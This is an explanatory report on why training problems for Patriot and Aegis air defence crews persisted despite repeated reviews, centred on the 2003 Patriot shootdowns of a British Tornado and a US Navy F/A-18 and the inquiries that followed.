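# Why known training problems for operators of automated defensive systems persist despite repeated reviews

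## How operators of automated air defences are trained, and how that training is reviewed

Automated air defence systems use radar and computers to find, track and classify aircraft and missiles, and can fire on them with little human help. The two best-known American examples are the Army's Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system in service since the early 1980s, and the Navy's Aegis, which controls the radar and missiles of cruisers and destroyers. Crews supervise both systems, and for decades reviewers have found the same faults in how the two services train them. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy spent more than ten years on research and concluded that Aegis operators had to practise, as teams, decisions their drills did not cover. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, an Army board criticised their training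 on similar grounds, which prompted Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) to recall the Navy's conclusion in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. Hawley (2017) wrote in *Patriot Wars* that the Army still had not fully corrected many of the deficiencies.

John Hawley, who contributed to both works, is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. Much of the public evidence about Patriot crews comes from him, partly because the Army's own investigation reports are classified. He draws on a wide literature by others to explain why supervising a machine is hard, but his account of how Patriot units train is based largely on what he and his team saw.

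### From detection to firing

In a Patriot battery, a tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant handle the air battle from a van called the engagement control station. The battalion above it coordinates several batteries from its own van. An older Army field manual, *FM 44-100-2*, lists a tactical director and an assistant at the battalion's consoles. As of 2017, an Air Force authority above the battalion had to approve any Patriot shot.

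The radar first detects an object, and the computer assigns it a type, such as aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes on radars). A wrong assignment, such as labelling an aircraft a missile, is called a misclassification. The crew then uses outside information that the computer lacks to judge whose object it is, whether it is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot. The decision to fire follows, and an operator can still abort the missile after launch.

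In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it. According to the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019), an Army profile of the enlisted operator's job, the officer authorises the launch and the enlisted soldier carries it out. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. A distracted crew therefore fails to engage a target in semi-automatic mode, but fails to stop a launch in automatic mode.

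Automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles leave crews so little time. Hawley (2007) noted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew in one of the 2003 shootdowns had less than ten seconds to decide. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space, in which the computer ran the battle once someone authorised it. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where mistakes of identity are much more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-none, giving operators few points at which they can steer an engagement short of halting it.

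On an Aegis warship, a larger team carries out the same sequence at consoles in the combat information center. Some of the team follow radar tracks, while others try to identify them from transponder replies, flight schedules and radio calls. A tactical action officer weighs the reports and directs the ship's weapons on behalf of the captain. Aegis can require a human action before a launch, or the crew can enter criteria in advance so that the ship engages any track that meets them unless someone intervenes. With a larger team, more people can examine a doubtful track, but it is harder to get a correct report from the person who sees it to the person who decides than it is for two soldiers sitting side by side.

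### Why supervising is a different job

In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the machine runs the process while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes when needed. The research that Hawley and colleagues gathered suggests that this job is harder than the old one for several reasons, although it sounds easier.

One problem is vigilance. People are poor at watching for a rare event during hours when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, told Hawley's laboratory that the shift was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The panic arises separately, because operators who have not been controlling the process lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and foreseeing what it will do next. They then notice abnormal events later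 and need time, which a Patriot crew may not have, to understand the situation and resume control.

Skills also fade without use, and in an automated system they may never form. An operator of a manual system can start with simple situations and work up, but a beginner on an automated system often has nothing to do until a situation requires an operator's full skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this problem in 1983. Gary Klein, who studies expert decisions, adds that software which filters information for the operator can hide the cues from which a novice would learn to recognise a pattern. Simulators help, but trainers cannot use them to reproduce faults that are still undiscovered.

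Operators are also expected to overrule the machine when it is wrong. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, but they keep a person there to catch the machine's mistakes. The operator then has to outperform the machine within seconds and with no time to prepare. The psychologist James Reason called this the Catch-22 of supervisory control.

Operators tend towards automation bias, which means they rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants and so fail to check it. Experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, which Hawley and colleagues review, suggest that operators check the underlying information less carefully when the machine provides a ready-made decision. Good automation makes this worse, because people stop checking after a long run of correct answers. But in other experiments, Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder found that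 people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them beforehand where and why it errs. They also estimated that users would do better with no automation when its reliability is below about 75 per cent.

Crews could learn when to trust the automated system and when to double-check it, provided its developers test for weaknesses and admit them. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues were unsure whether even well-prepared operators could do this in practice. By 2017, Hawley was more doubtful and no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. He was certain, though, that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

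### The steps of training and who owns them

Patriot training begins at the Army's air defence school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. An enlisted fire control operator (job code 14E) takes a course of almost 20 weeks. In 2019, according to the Fort Sill Tribune, the course had three phases, covering the control station, the radar, and tactical operations, in which students fought simulated air battles. The school ran more than 30 classes a year, with about 16 students in each. The same soldiers also learn to maintain the radar, the antenna masts and the power plant, and to drive the truck that moves them. In 2006, when the course lasted 19 weeks, Hawley and colleagues estimated that maintenance took up more than half of it. The school also has a selective course for experienced people, Patriot Top Gun, which grew out of reports from the 2003 war, according to the U.S. Army's *ADA Patriot Top Gun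 Course*.

The Army planned to open a new specialty, 14W, in October 2026 for soldiers who would both operate and repair Patriot and the longer-range THAAD system. Terrill (2026) reported in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* that 14W would merge 14E with 14T, the launcher crews' specialty, but an Army personnel officer told the news site Task & Purpose that both old jobs would stay and become slightly smaller.

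The schools have also moved to a new command. For most of the relevant period they reported to Training and Doctrine Command, which the Army has since merged with Army Futures Command to form Transformation and Training Command (AUSA, *Army Inactivates Training and Doctrine Command*). The new command began on 2 October 2025 (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*). Under it, a renamed Combined Arms Command oversees doctrine, education and training across the Army, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov.

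After school, operators learn on the job, and the American system qualifies them quickly. Hawley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that an enlisted soldier starting from nothing could qualify at the console in about nine months, and an officer in about eight. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and a US air traffic controller for en route flights, who does similar work, needed 28 to 40. The American figures came from conversations with specialists. The Israeli total includes a three-month basic course for officers, but even without it, Israeli officers took more than three times as long to qualify. Israeli crews also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty at once. The psychologist Donald Norman puts the minimum for an entry-level expert in any complex activity at 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work; other researchers say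 10,000, depending on what they count as an expert. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that the Israelis or the controllers had found the right length. They wanted the Army to study how long training should take instead of deciding by administrative convenience.

When hardware or software changes, soldiers already in units need new equipment training. The programme office that buys the equipment arranges this training, so the person responsible for it is an acquisition official whose main job is delivering the equipment. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2003 that the "Army continues to field new equipment without adequate training." Hawley and Mares watched a Patriot unit complete its scheduled training events on new software without reaching the performance goals (*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control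 Teams*, 2007).

The unit handles the rest of the training. A battalion's commander and operations officer plan it, under the large command to which the battalion belongs. For most forces in the United States, that was Forces Command until December 2025, when the Army merged it into a new Western Hemisphere Command. So one part of the Army teaches individual operators, another introduces the new software, and a third trains the operators to work as a crew.

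In well-designed unit training, crews learn mostly from the scenario. Trainers analyse the job, list the skills it needs, write a simulated air battle that calls for those skills, and decide beforehand what counts as good performance. Afterwards they tell the crew why its decisions were right or wrong. Hawley and colleagues more often saw something like free play, with crews running scenarios under little supervision and getting little feedback. They also saw units teach the air battle the way they taught crews to set up a launcher, by rote drill, in which trainees practise a fixed sequence of actions and are judged on whether they did each step correctly. Rote drill works for launchers, but an air battle has no fixed order of steps, and a trainee can pass every task without understanding the fight. Hawley and colleagues wanted units to build adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise and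 handle situations that the drills did not cover, on top of sound routine skills, which they thought were also weaker than they should be.

The last step is certification, the formal judgement that a crew or ship is ready for operational duty. Biggs (2008), in *Missile Defense Certification*, a Navy lieutenant's thesis, uses a 2004 US Strategic Command directive to distinguish certification from qualification and "mission ready" status. Qualification means that someone has demonstrated a particular skill to a set standard. "Mission ready" is a commander's broader judgement that also covers equipment, leadership and staffing. Patriot units certify at brigade level, with guidance from the training command, through twelve progressive exercises called gunnery tables. In the battalion programme that Hawley and Mares described, the first four tables cover basic skills, the next four intermediate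 and the last four advanced. Table VIII qualifies a unit to deploy, according to a battalion's master evaluator in the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*. Under Hawley and Mares's grouping, a unit can therefore deploy before completing the advanced tables.

The commander of the Navy's surface forces sets the training requirements for Aegis ships. At the time of Biggs's thesis, that command also kept the results in a database to track each ship's progress and compare trends. Biggs urged the Patriot community to consider something similar. He observed that the after-action reports commanders submit often explain the outcome of an exercise without showing how individual crews were doing. This makes it hard for anyone outside the unit to tell whether a weakness is new.

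### The kinds of review

A board of inquiry is an official military investigation of a particular incident. Its members can question the crew and study classified records, so they can learn more than anyone else about what happened at the console. But their view is narrow because they examine only that incident. General Vane had the boards' findings on the 2003 shootdowns, but he asked Hawley's laboratory for a separate study because he wanted to know how such incidents had become almost inevitable in the air defence branch. A board can recommend a reprimand for an officer or a higher standard for a whole branch, but senior commanders decide whether to act on its recommendations.

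In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use a new version of the system under realistic conditions before units receive it. The results feed into materiel release, the Army's formal decision that equipment or software may go to units. A test can repeatedly show crew and machine failing together without anyone being hurt, but poor preparation can ruin it. If the soldiers arrive half-trained, evaluators cannot tell whether the software or the crew caused a bad result, and Hawley saw planners in 2006 rewrite test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, calls a test that takes place without adding to knowledge a "hollow test." Army testers also treated soldier performance as a support matter rather than part of system performance, and thought questionnaires could mostly cover it, but operators new to a system are badly placed to report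 what they have not understood.

A programme manager has to respond to test findings about equipment, but the Army's evaluator judged in 2006 that it had no authority to demand a training plan from the commands that run schools and units.

Research studies can trace a problem back through years of design choices, staffing and habit, which is what Vane wanted, but nobody has to act on their findings. Hawley's project lasted because people kept asking for it. When Vane moved on in 2005, the team briefed the next commander, who extended the work by at least a year. Researchers can also miss the problems they are meant to find. In 2007 Hawley reviewed some 20 years of Patriot assessments under MANPRINT, the Army's programme for considering people, staffing and training during the design of equipment. The early ones dealt mostly with displays and controls, and he found no discussion of supervisory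 control or inadequate training in any of them. Test results had begun to show the problem, but people dismissed it as a training matter for units to fix later, and for the most part nobody did. For Patriot, the record before 2003 therefore contains fewer clear warnings than the phrase "repeated reviews" might suggest.

The Defense Science Board, an outside panel with more standing, examined Patriot in 2004 at the request of the Pentagon's chief acquisition official. A month after Hawley's team briefed Vane, the board made similar recommendations on training. This is among the better confirmations of Hawley's findings, although both groups studied the same incidents and most of the board's report is classified. The board gave its advice to the acquisition official, who buys weapons but does not run the Army's schools.

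Auditors at the Government Accountability Office compare many programmes at once and report to Congress, which controls the money. They can embarrass a service in public and make recommendations, but they cannot order a unit to train differently.

Hawley credits General Eric Shinseki, a former Army chief of staff, with the view that people have only observed a lesson, not learned it, until something changes as a result. This standard is useful, but a change can follow from a lesson and still fail to address the problem. After 2003 the Army put incidents like the shootdowns into its training and taught operators how to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley and colleagues had warned in 2006 that simply adding known surprises to the scenarios would make them routine, and that the next surprise would probably be different. In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003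 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as expected.

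## Patriot before and during the 2003 Iraq war

Patriot entered service in January 1984 with an automatic mode that the Army told its crews not to use. Hawley, who worked on studies for Patriot's development from the late 1970s, recalls that the mode was included because the control logic was available from Safeguard, which the United States had traded away in an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and because the Army could imagine Cold War situations in which a mostly automatic defence would help. For a nuclear war, Safeguard's planners had accepted a very high risk of error, but the Army could not accept that risk with Patriot.

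Some people in the Army still wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode. Hawley's early studies supported semi-automatic mode instead, at least for attacks by aircraft, because the engagement software was "brittle", meaning that it handled clear cases well and ambiguous ones badly. A computer that classifies tracks by fixed criteria will accept any object that meets them. In semi-automatic mode, which was only slightly more automated than the older Hawk missile system, the crew could deal with the doubtful cases. The Army's first tactical guidance therefore ruled out automatic mode, but commanders could later reverse that instruction without changing the equipment or retraining anyone.

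### After the 1991 Gulf War

Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Hawley heard of several close calls in which classification or identification errors nearly led to fratricide, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, and the Army was very pleased with it after the war. The number of Scuds it had destroyed was disputed. The physicist Theodore Postol told a congressional committee in April 1992 that optical evidence pointed to high miss rates.

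The Army's trust in automatic mode grew anyway. According to Hawley, the Army also lowered the experience level of its crews and cut individual and crew training. He gives no figures for these cuts, so their effect is hard to judge.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes a briefing on friendly fire that the Army's lessons-learned centre prepared soon after the 2003 war. According to the briefing, tactical control officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". CNA (2018), a research centre that analyses military operations, likewise found that Patriot training and doctrine did not stress watching air traffic or comparing the battery's radar picture with information from elsewhere. Crews were therefore out of practice in the skills they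 needed to notice that the computer had misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

The clean record of 1991 may also have been a poor guide to how later crews would perform. Bainbridge had suggested in the 1980s that the first generation of automated systems might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work by hand. If that was true of Patriot, the Army was learning to trust the system partly because of skills that newer operators would not have.

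### The 1992 warning

In 1992 Hawley was working on a command and control project for the air defence branch at Fort Bliss and reading the research on people and automation. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot's automatic mode as it had in the Gulf War. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, without success, and set out his case in an unpublished paper. The project ended and he moved on to other work.

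It is difficult to establish exactly what Hawley predicted. The version he published with Mares and Giammanco as *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) cites research from as late as 2004 and discusses the Iraq war, so parts of it are clearly new. Better evidence comes from his 1994 research note, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, about work he did for the Army Research Institute between October 1992 and September 1993. In it, he warned that operators who became supervisors of automated systems could lose both awareness and skill, and that the problems caused by badly designed automation often appear at critical moments and when the pace is high.

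The 1994 warning fits what happened in 2003, but it was about automated command systems in general. Hawley also wrote that air defence crews needed computer support because they had so little time, and that researchers did not know how to keep operators meaningfully involved without losing some of the benefits of automation. His remedy was a personal-computer simulator for testing other ways of dividing the work. An Army officer could have read the note as a case for more research and seen no reason to change Patriot training that year. Few officers are likely to have seen it, since the institute sent it only to the Defense Department's technical archive.

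In 2004 Hawley gave his old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A few days later, one of the inquiry's technical specialists told Hawley that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The specialist already knew the outcome, and the story comes from Hawley himself. Hawley is more modest, saying that people in his profession can predict very well what kinds of errors operators will make, but not when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

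### What the MANPRINT assessments recorded

The Army also had a programme, MANPRINT, that should have caught the problem. After an operational test in 2006 produced more friendly-fire errors, the officer who represented Patriot's users in its development asked Hawley how 20 years of MANPRINT work could have missed everything he was describing. That question prompted the review Hawley published in 2007.

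As upgrades gradually turned Patriot's operators into supervisors, the assessors mostly kept to their original methods of checking the equipment against the military's human engineering standard and questioning panels of experts. These methods can reveal an unreadable symbol or an awkward switch, but not how often a crew will catch a wrongly classified track. To measure that, testers have to show crews wrongly classified tracks and count how many they catch.

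The documents also do not mention failures elsewhere that specialists had written about at length, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Vincennes, and the collapse in the 1990s of a new American air traffic control system that had cost $3.5 billion. Each raised questions about how people supervise automation, and those questions applied to Patriot too. Hawley puts part of the blame on how the Army set up MANPRINT in 1985 and 1986. The Army divided the work among separate specialties, including human factors engineering, personnel and training, and told them to integrate their findings but created no means of doing so. A crew that cannot supervise its computer is a problem for several of these specialties, and none of them took it up.

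A series of operational tests showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for this but never tested the assumption. Labelling the crews' errors as training issues let upgrades go forward, because the fault no longer seemed to lie in the system. Most of these training issues went unfixed.

Meanwhile the developers looked for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence and better ways of recognising targets. Operator training and unit procedures did not include what the developers knew about the misclassifications, even though the Army was relying on crews to catch these errors.

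Hawley does not count the problems that people set aside as training issues, and he concedes that someone may have noticed the larger issues without writing them down. He criticises his own profession along with the contractor, the programme office and the testers. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had exposed communications problems when air defence systems had to distinguish friend from foe. His remarks confirm the part of Hawley's account that says tests gave warning about identification, but they do not cover what happened to the training problems.

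### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), the second of a pair of Tornados was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq.

Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which identifies them as friendly by replying automatically to a signal from a ground station. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked its switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely reason was a power loss that the cockpit warnings did not show, so the crew did not know to follow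 the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

The Patriot battery near their route was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It therefore had a poor picture of what else was flying. It could send the encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

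The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the descending aircraft met them. The screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

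The board found that the Tornado had followed the published heights and speeds, but that the procedures were written without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Early press reports had suggested instead that the Tornado missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft.

The board described the Patriot crew as "fully trained" but listed their training among eight contributory factors. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and spent too little time on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. A British newspaper report in the AI Incident Database called the crew inexperienced, but they could still have completed every required course.

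The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, while the Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. The figures may measure from different starting points, but neither source explains its starting point. The difference matters because the board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. A crew trained to look for false alarms might well have waited if it had a minute. With less than ten seconds, better training would have helped little, and the remedy would have had to come from the software, the rules or the radio links.

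US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin, presenting the RAF board's findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

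### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody died. Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover.

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This made the routine command to bring a launcher to ready much more dangerous, because it would fire a missile if the system had already selected a track to engage.

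By 2 April, Patriot units had moved into central Iraq to protect advancing troops under threat of chemical attack. Two Navy F/A-18s had finished a bombing mission over Baghdad and were flying south to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. An E-3 radar surveillance aircraft was tracking them and had reported them as friendly. According to CNA, Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and had not matched its tracks to the E-3's.

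According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery then reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for itself and the unit it was defending, and the reports reinforced one another.

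The tactical director at the battalion then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

CNA supports Hawley's central point that an operator ordered the batteries to switch to operate mode and the system engaged a few seconds later without a further command. CNA adds that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order and had not been following the information that marked the aircraft as friendly. But according to Central Command's summary, as reported by the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, the officers meant to fire and were wrong about the target,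 whereas if Hawley and CNA are right, the battalion fired unintentionally because of a safeguard that was at most eleven days old and that crews had had little chance to practise using.

It is also uncertain what the radar detected. CNA writes that Patriot misclassified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In 2017, however, Hawley described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. On this account, there was no object where the computer showed a missile, and the interceptor, a newer type that finds its target with its own radar seeker, searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If interference affected both batteries, the crews were mistaken in taking their two reports as independent confirmation.

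Hawley maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and he objected when an Army board proposed reprimanding the tactical director. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that, according to the investigation, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures in the F/A-18 case. The public summary did not identify the procedures, so it is hard to know whether the crew departed from their training or the training had never prepared them to follow the procedures under pressure. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

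### Two fratricides in eleven engagements

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two fratricides killed three aircrew and made up 18 per cent of engagements, a rate that Hawley and General Vane both considered unacceptable.

This rate depends heavily on how few enemy missiles there were. In the unclassified summary of its Patriot study, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days and nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one.

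The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of Patriot's real error rate. Suppose that one misclassification leads to an engagement for every 20,000 friendly sorties:

- Expected fratricides: 41,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2
- Correct engagements of enemy missiles: 9
- Share of all engagements that are fratricides: 2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18 per cent

A system that makes a fatal mistake on only 0.005 per cent of friendly flights can thus be wrong in almost one shot out of five. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles and the system had engaged them all, the same error rate on friendly flights would have produced two fratricides in 902 engagements, or about 0.2 per cent. A habit of trusting the computer might therefore suit a heavy missile attack but not the war that crews fought in 2003. The board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor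 match for conditions in Iraq.

Errors this rare are also difficult to find in tests. At one fatal error per 20,000 flights, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have about a 95 per cent chance of ending without a fratricide. Testers are more likely to detect the problem if they count all misclassifications, including those that do not lead to a launch. Patriot's tests had revealed some misclassifications.

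The illustration uses an error rate chosen to match the outcome, and two events are too few to establish a true rate. Sorties are also a rough measure of exposure, since some aircraft flew past several batteries and others may have flown past none. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 American and allied batteries in the field, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

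Caution would also have been risky, because crews feared chemical warheads and a missile that got through might have killed many people. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and none of them caused damage or loss of life. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Any training that teaches crews to doubt the computer also has to teach them when to rely on it and fire.

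### The Army Research Laboratory's causal model

In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train. Hawley meant to use the resulting model to answer Vane's question about the branch as a whole, not to reconstruct each operator's actions.

The model starts with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate tasks and users adopt the result without thinking enough about the operators who remain. Patriot's operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, but during design and testing the Army paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and the computer would be together.

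The unresolved misclassifications and what the inquiries called a "blind faith in technology" made this worse. After 1991 the branch's culture encouraged crews to fire early and trust the system without question, and rote drills strengthened the habit. Crews who performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat, and their commanders agreed, because the evaluations measured the same drills. Assignment practices also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at battery and battalion level. The team concluded that these conditions produced automation bias.

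On this view, most of the responsibility lies with developers, trainers and commanders who made decisions years before the war. Hawley also stresses that each upgrade changed the crew's job only a little, and that no one ever had to decide whether soldiers trained as operators could work as supervisors.

The RAF board and the Defense Science Board support much of this. Both found that crews had learned to trust the system, and the RAF board thought that this had contributed to the Tornado's loss. But Hawley's team had read the American inquiry reports before it built its model, so those reports do not independently confirm it. The team also did not compare the crews involved with the many others who served in the war without shooting at a friendly aircraft. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries, whose crews presumably had much the same training and culture. Shared training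 and culture can explain why the whole force was at risk, but they cannot explain why particular crews fired without local circumstances, such as the missing radio equipment and the Tornado's dead transponder.

The RAF board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board found more broadly that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The military had therefore left a known equipment fault uncorrected, as well as the training problems. This counts against any explanation of the training failures that assumes the services reliably fix their hardware and neglect only their people.

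## The reviews of the 2003 shootdowns and the test that repeated the errors

Four reviews of the shootdowns dealt with how Patriot crews had trained. The US Army and the Royal Air Force each ran a board of inquiry, and the Defense Science Board set up a task force on Patriot's performance. General Vane commissioned the fourth, an Army Research Laboratory study that became the Patriot Vigilance project. The project took its name from Vane's complaint about a "lack of vigilance" among operators.

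| Review | Task | Main evidence | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army board | Establish how the shootdowns happened | Technical and operational details of the incidents | Phrases that Hawley quotes |
| RAF board | Find the causes of the Tornado's loss | Accident data recorder, wreckage, British and American witness statements | Ministry of Defence summary, May 2004 |
| Defense Science Board task force | Draw lessons for Patriot and its planned successor, MEADS | About 40 briefings by the Army, contractors and outside analysts | Short summary, January 2005 |
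| Patriot Vigilance project | Explain how the air defence branch reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable | Inquiry documents, interviews around Fort Bliss, observation of crews in training | Laboratory reports from 2005 onwards |

The four reviews were not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations would be. British and American investigators shared information on the Tornado, and Hawley's team read the inquiry documents. Colonel Rob Jassey, who represented Patriot's users in the Army's training command, briefed the Defense Science Board's task force twice and later asked Hawley's team for a second round of work. However, the task force finished in June 2004, before Hawley's team briefed Vane in October, so it cannot have taken its view of training from that briefing.

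### Four criticisms of the training

The Army board's report was the bluntest of the reviews. It is classified, but Hawley quotes from it in papers that the Army cleared for release. The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". It objected to "rote drills" where crews needed "high-level judgment", and it wanted the Army to "re-look the level of expertise" that the system required. On this view, a crew could fully meet the Army's standard and still be unfit to fight an air battle. The finding is more credible because the board was criticising its own service.

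The RAF board made a narrower criticism, that the crew's training had covered too little about Iraq's weapons and about false alarms. An army could address that criticism fairly easily by briefing crews on the enemy's missiles and adding false alarms to the simulator, without lengthening a course or changing anyone's career.

The RAF board had no power to make the US Army do even this. The Ministry of Defence published five of the board's 12 recommendations, along with three more from the RAF commander who reviewed them. These eight deal mainly with the Tornado's transponder, airspace planning and liaison between headquarters. The board asked that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers at US Central Command follow up on what the Americans did. When Caplin announced the findings to Parliament, he named the transponder, the computer's classification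 criteria and the rules of engagement as contributory factors. He left out training, although the summary he placed in the House of Commons library that day included it.

The Defense Science Board treated training as one part of a design problem. Its task force wanted operators to have more control over engagements, and expected this to require new software, new displays and different training. The recommendations in the public summary do not include training, but an unclassified passage from the full report, quoted by Hawley, states that crews should be able to train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The task force had heard little about training. Only one briefing on its published list has training in its title, and it was Jassey's, on the move from Patriot to MEADS.

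Hawley's team gave Vane two recommendations. The Army should re-examine how Patriot divided work between operators and computer, so that soldiers, not the computer, decided whether to fire. It should also develop more effective crews, a recommendation for which the team borrowed the Army board's phrase about re-looking expertise. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley explained that the team had deliberately written "expertise" instead of "training". They meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using deep technical and tactical knowledge. Soldiers gain it partly from courses, but also from suitable jobs, mentors and, above all, time.

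All four reviews found that existing training had not prepared crews to catch the computer's mistakes, but the remedies they implied differed greatly in scope. New lesson content could address the RAF board's criticism, while addressing the laboratory's would require changing how long soldiers stayed in a job and who taught them. The Army could therefore make a real change in response to the reviews without addressing the laboratory's broader criticism.

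### Individuals, design or training

The Army board's proposed reprimand of the battalion's tactical director was the only public finding aimed at an individual. It is hard to reconcile with the board's own view of the training, because if the standard was too low, a soldier who met it had limited means of doing better. A reprimand would make more sense if the director broke a procedure that crews had properly learned, but the public record does not show whether that happened.

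The RAF board spread responsibility over its eight contributory factors. It concluded that the navigator had not switched off the Tornado's transponder, and that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board was more cautious about causes, describing a "complex chain of events and failures" and warning that investigators often lacked the data to determine exactly what had failed. It mainly criticised the IFF system, the poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and Patriot's heavily automatic design.

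The task force's sources may have influenced that emphasis. Its government adviser came from the Army office that managed missile defence programmes, and he gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting, including one on the friendly fire investigation. But the task force also later heard from Air Force investigators and from CNA, the research centre whose account of the F/A-18 incident differs from Central Command's.

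Hawley's team attributed the shootdowns mainly to decisions made years before the war. Responsibility for those decisions is hard to assign because many of the people who made them had probably left their posts. None of the published findings names a command that had to raise the training standard or sets a date for doing so.

### What the laboratory asked for in 2006

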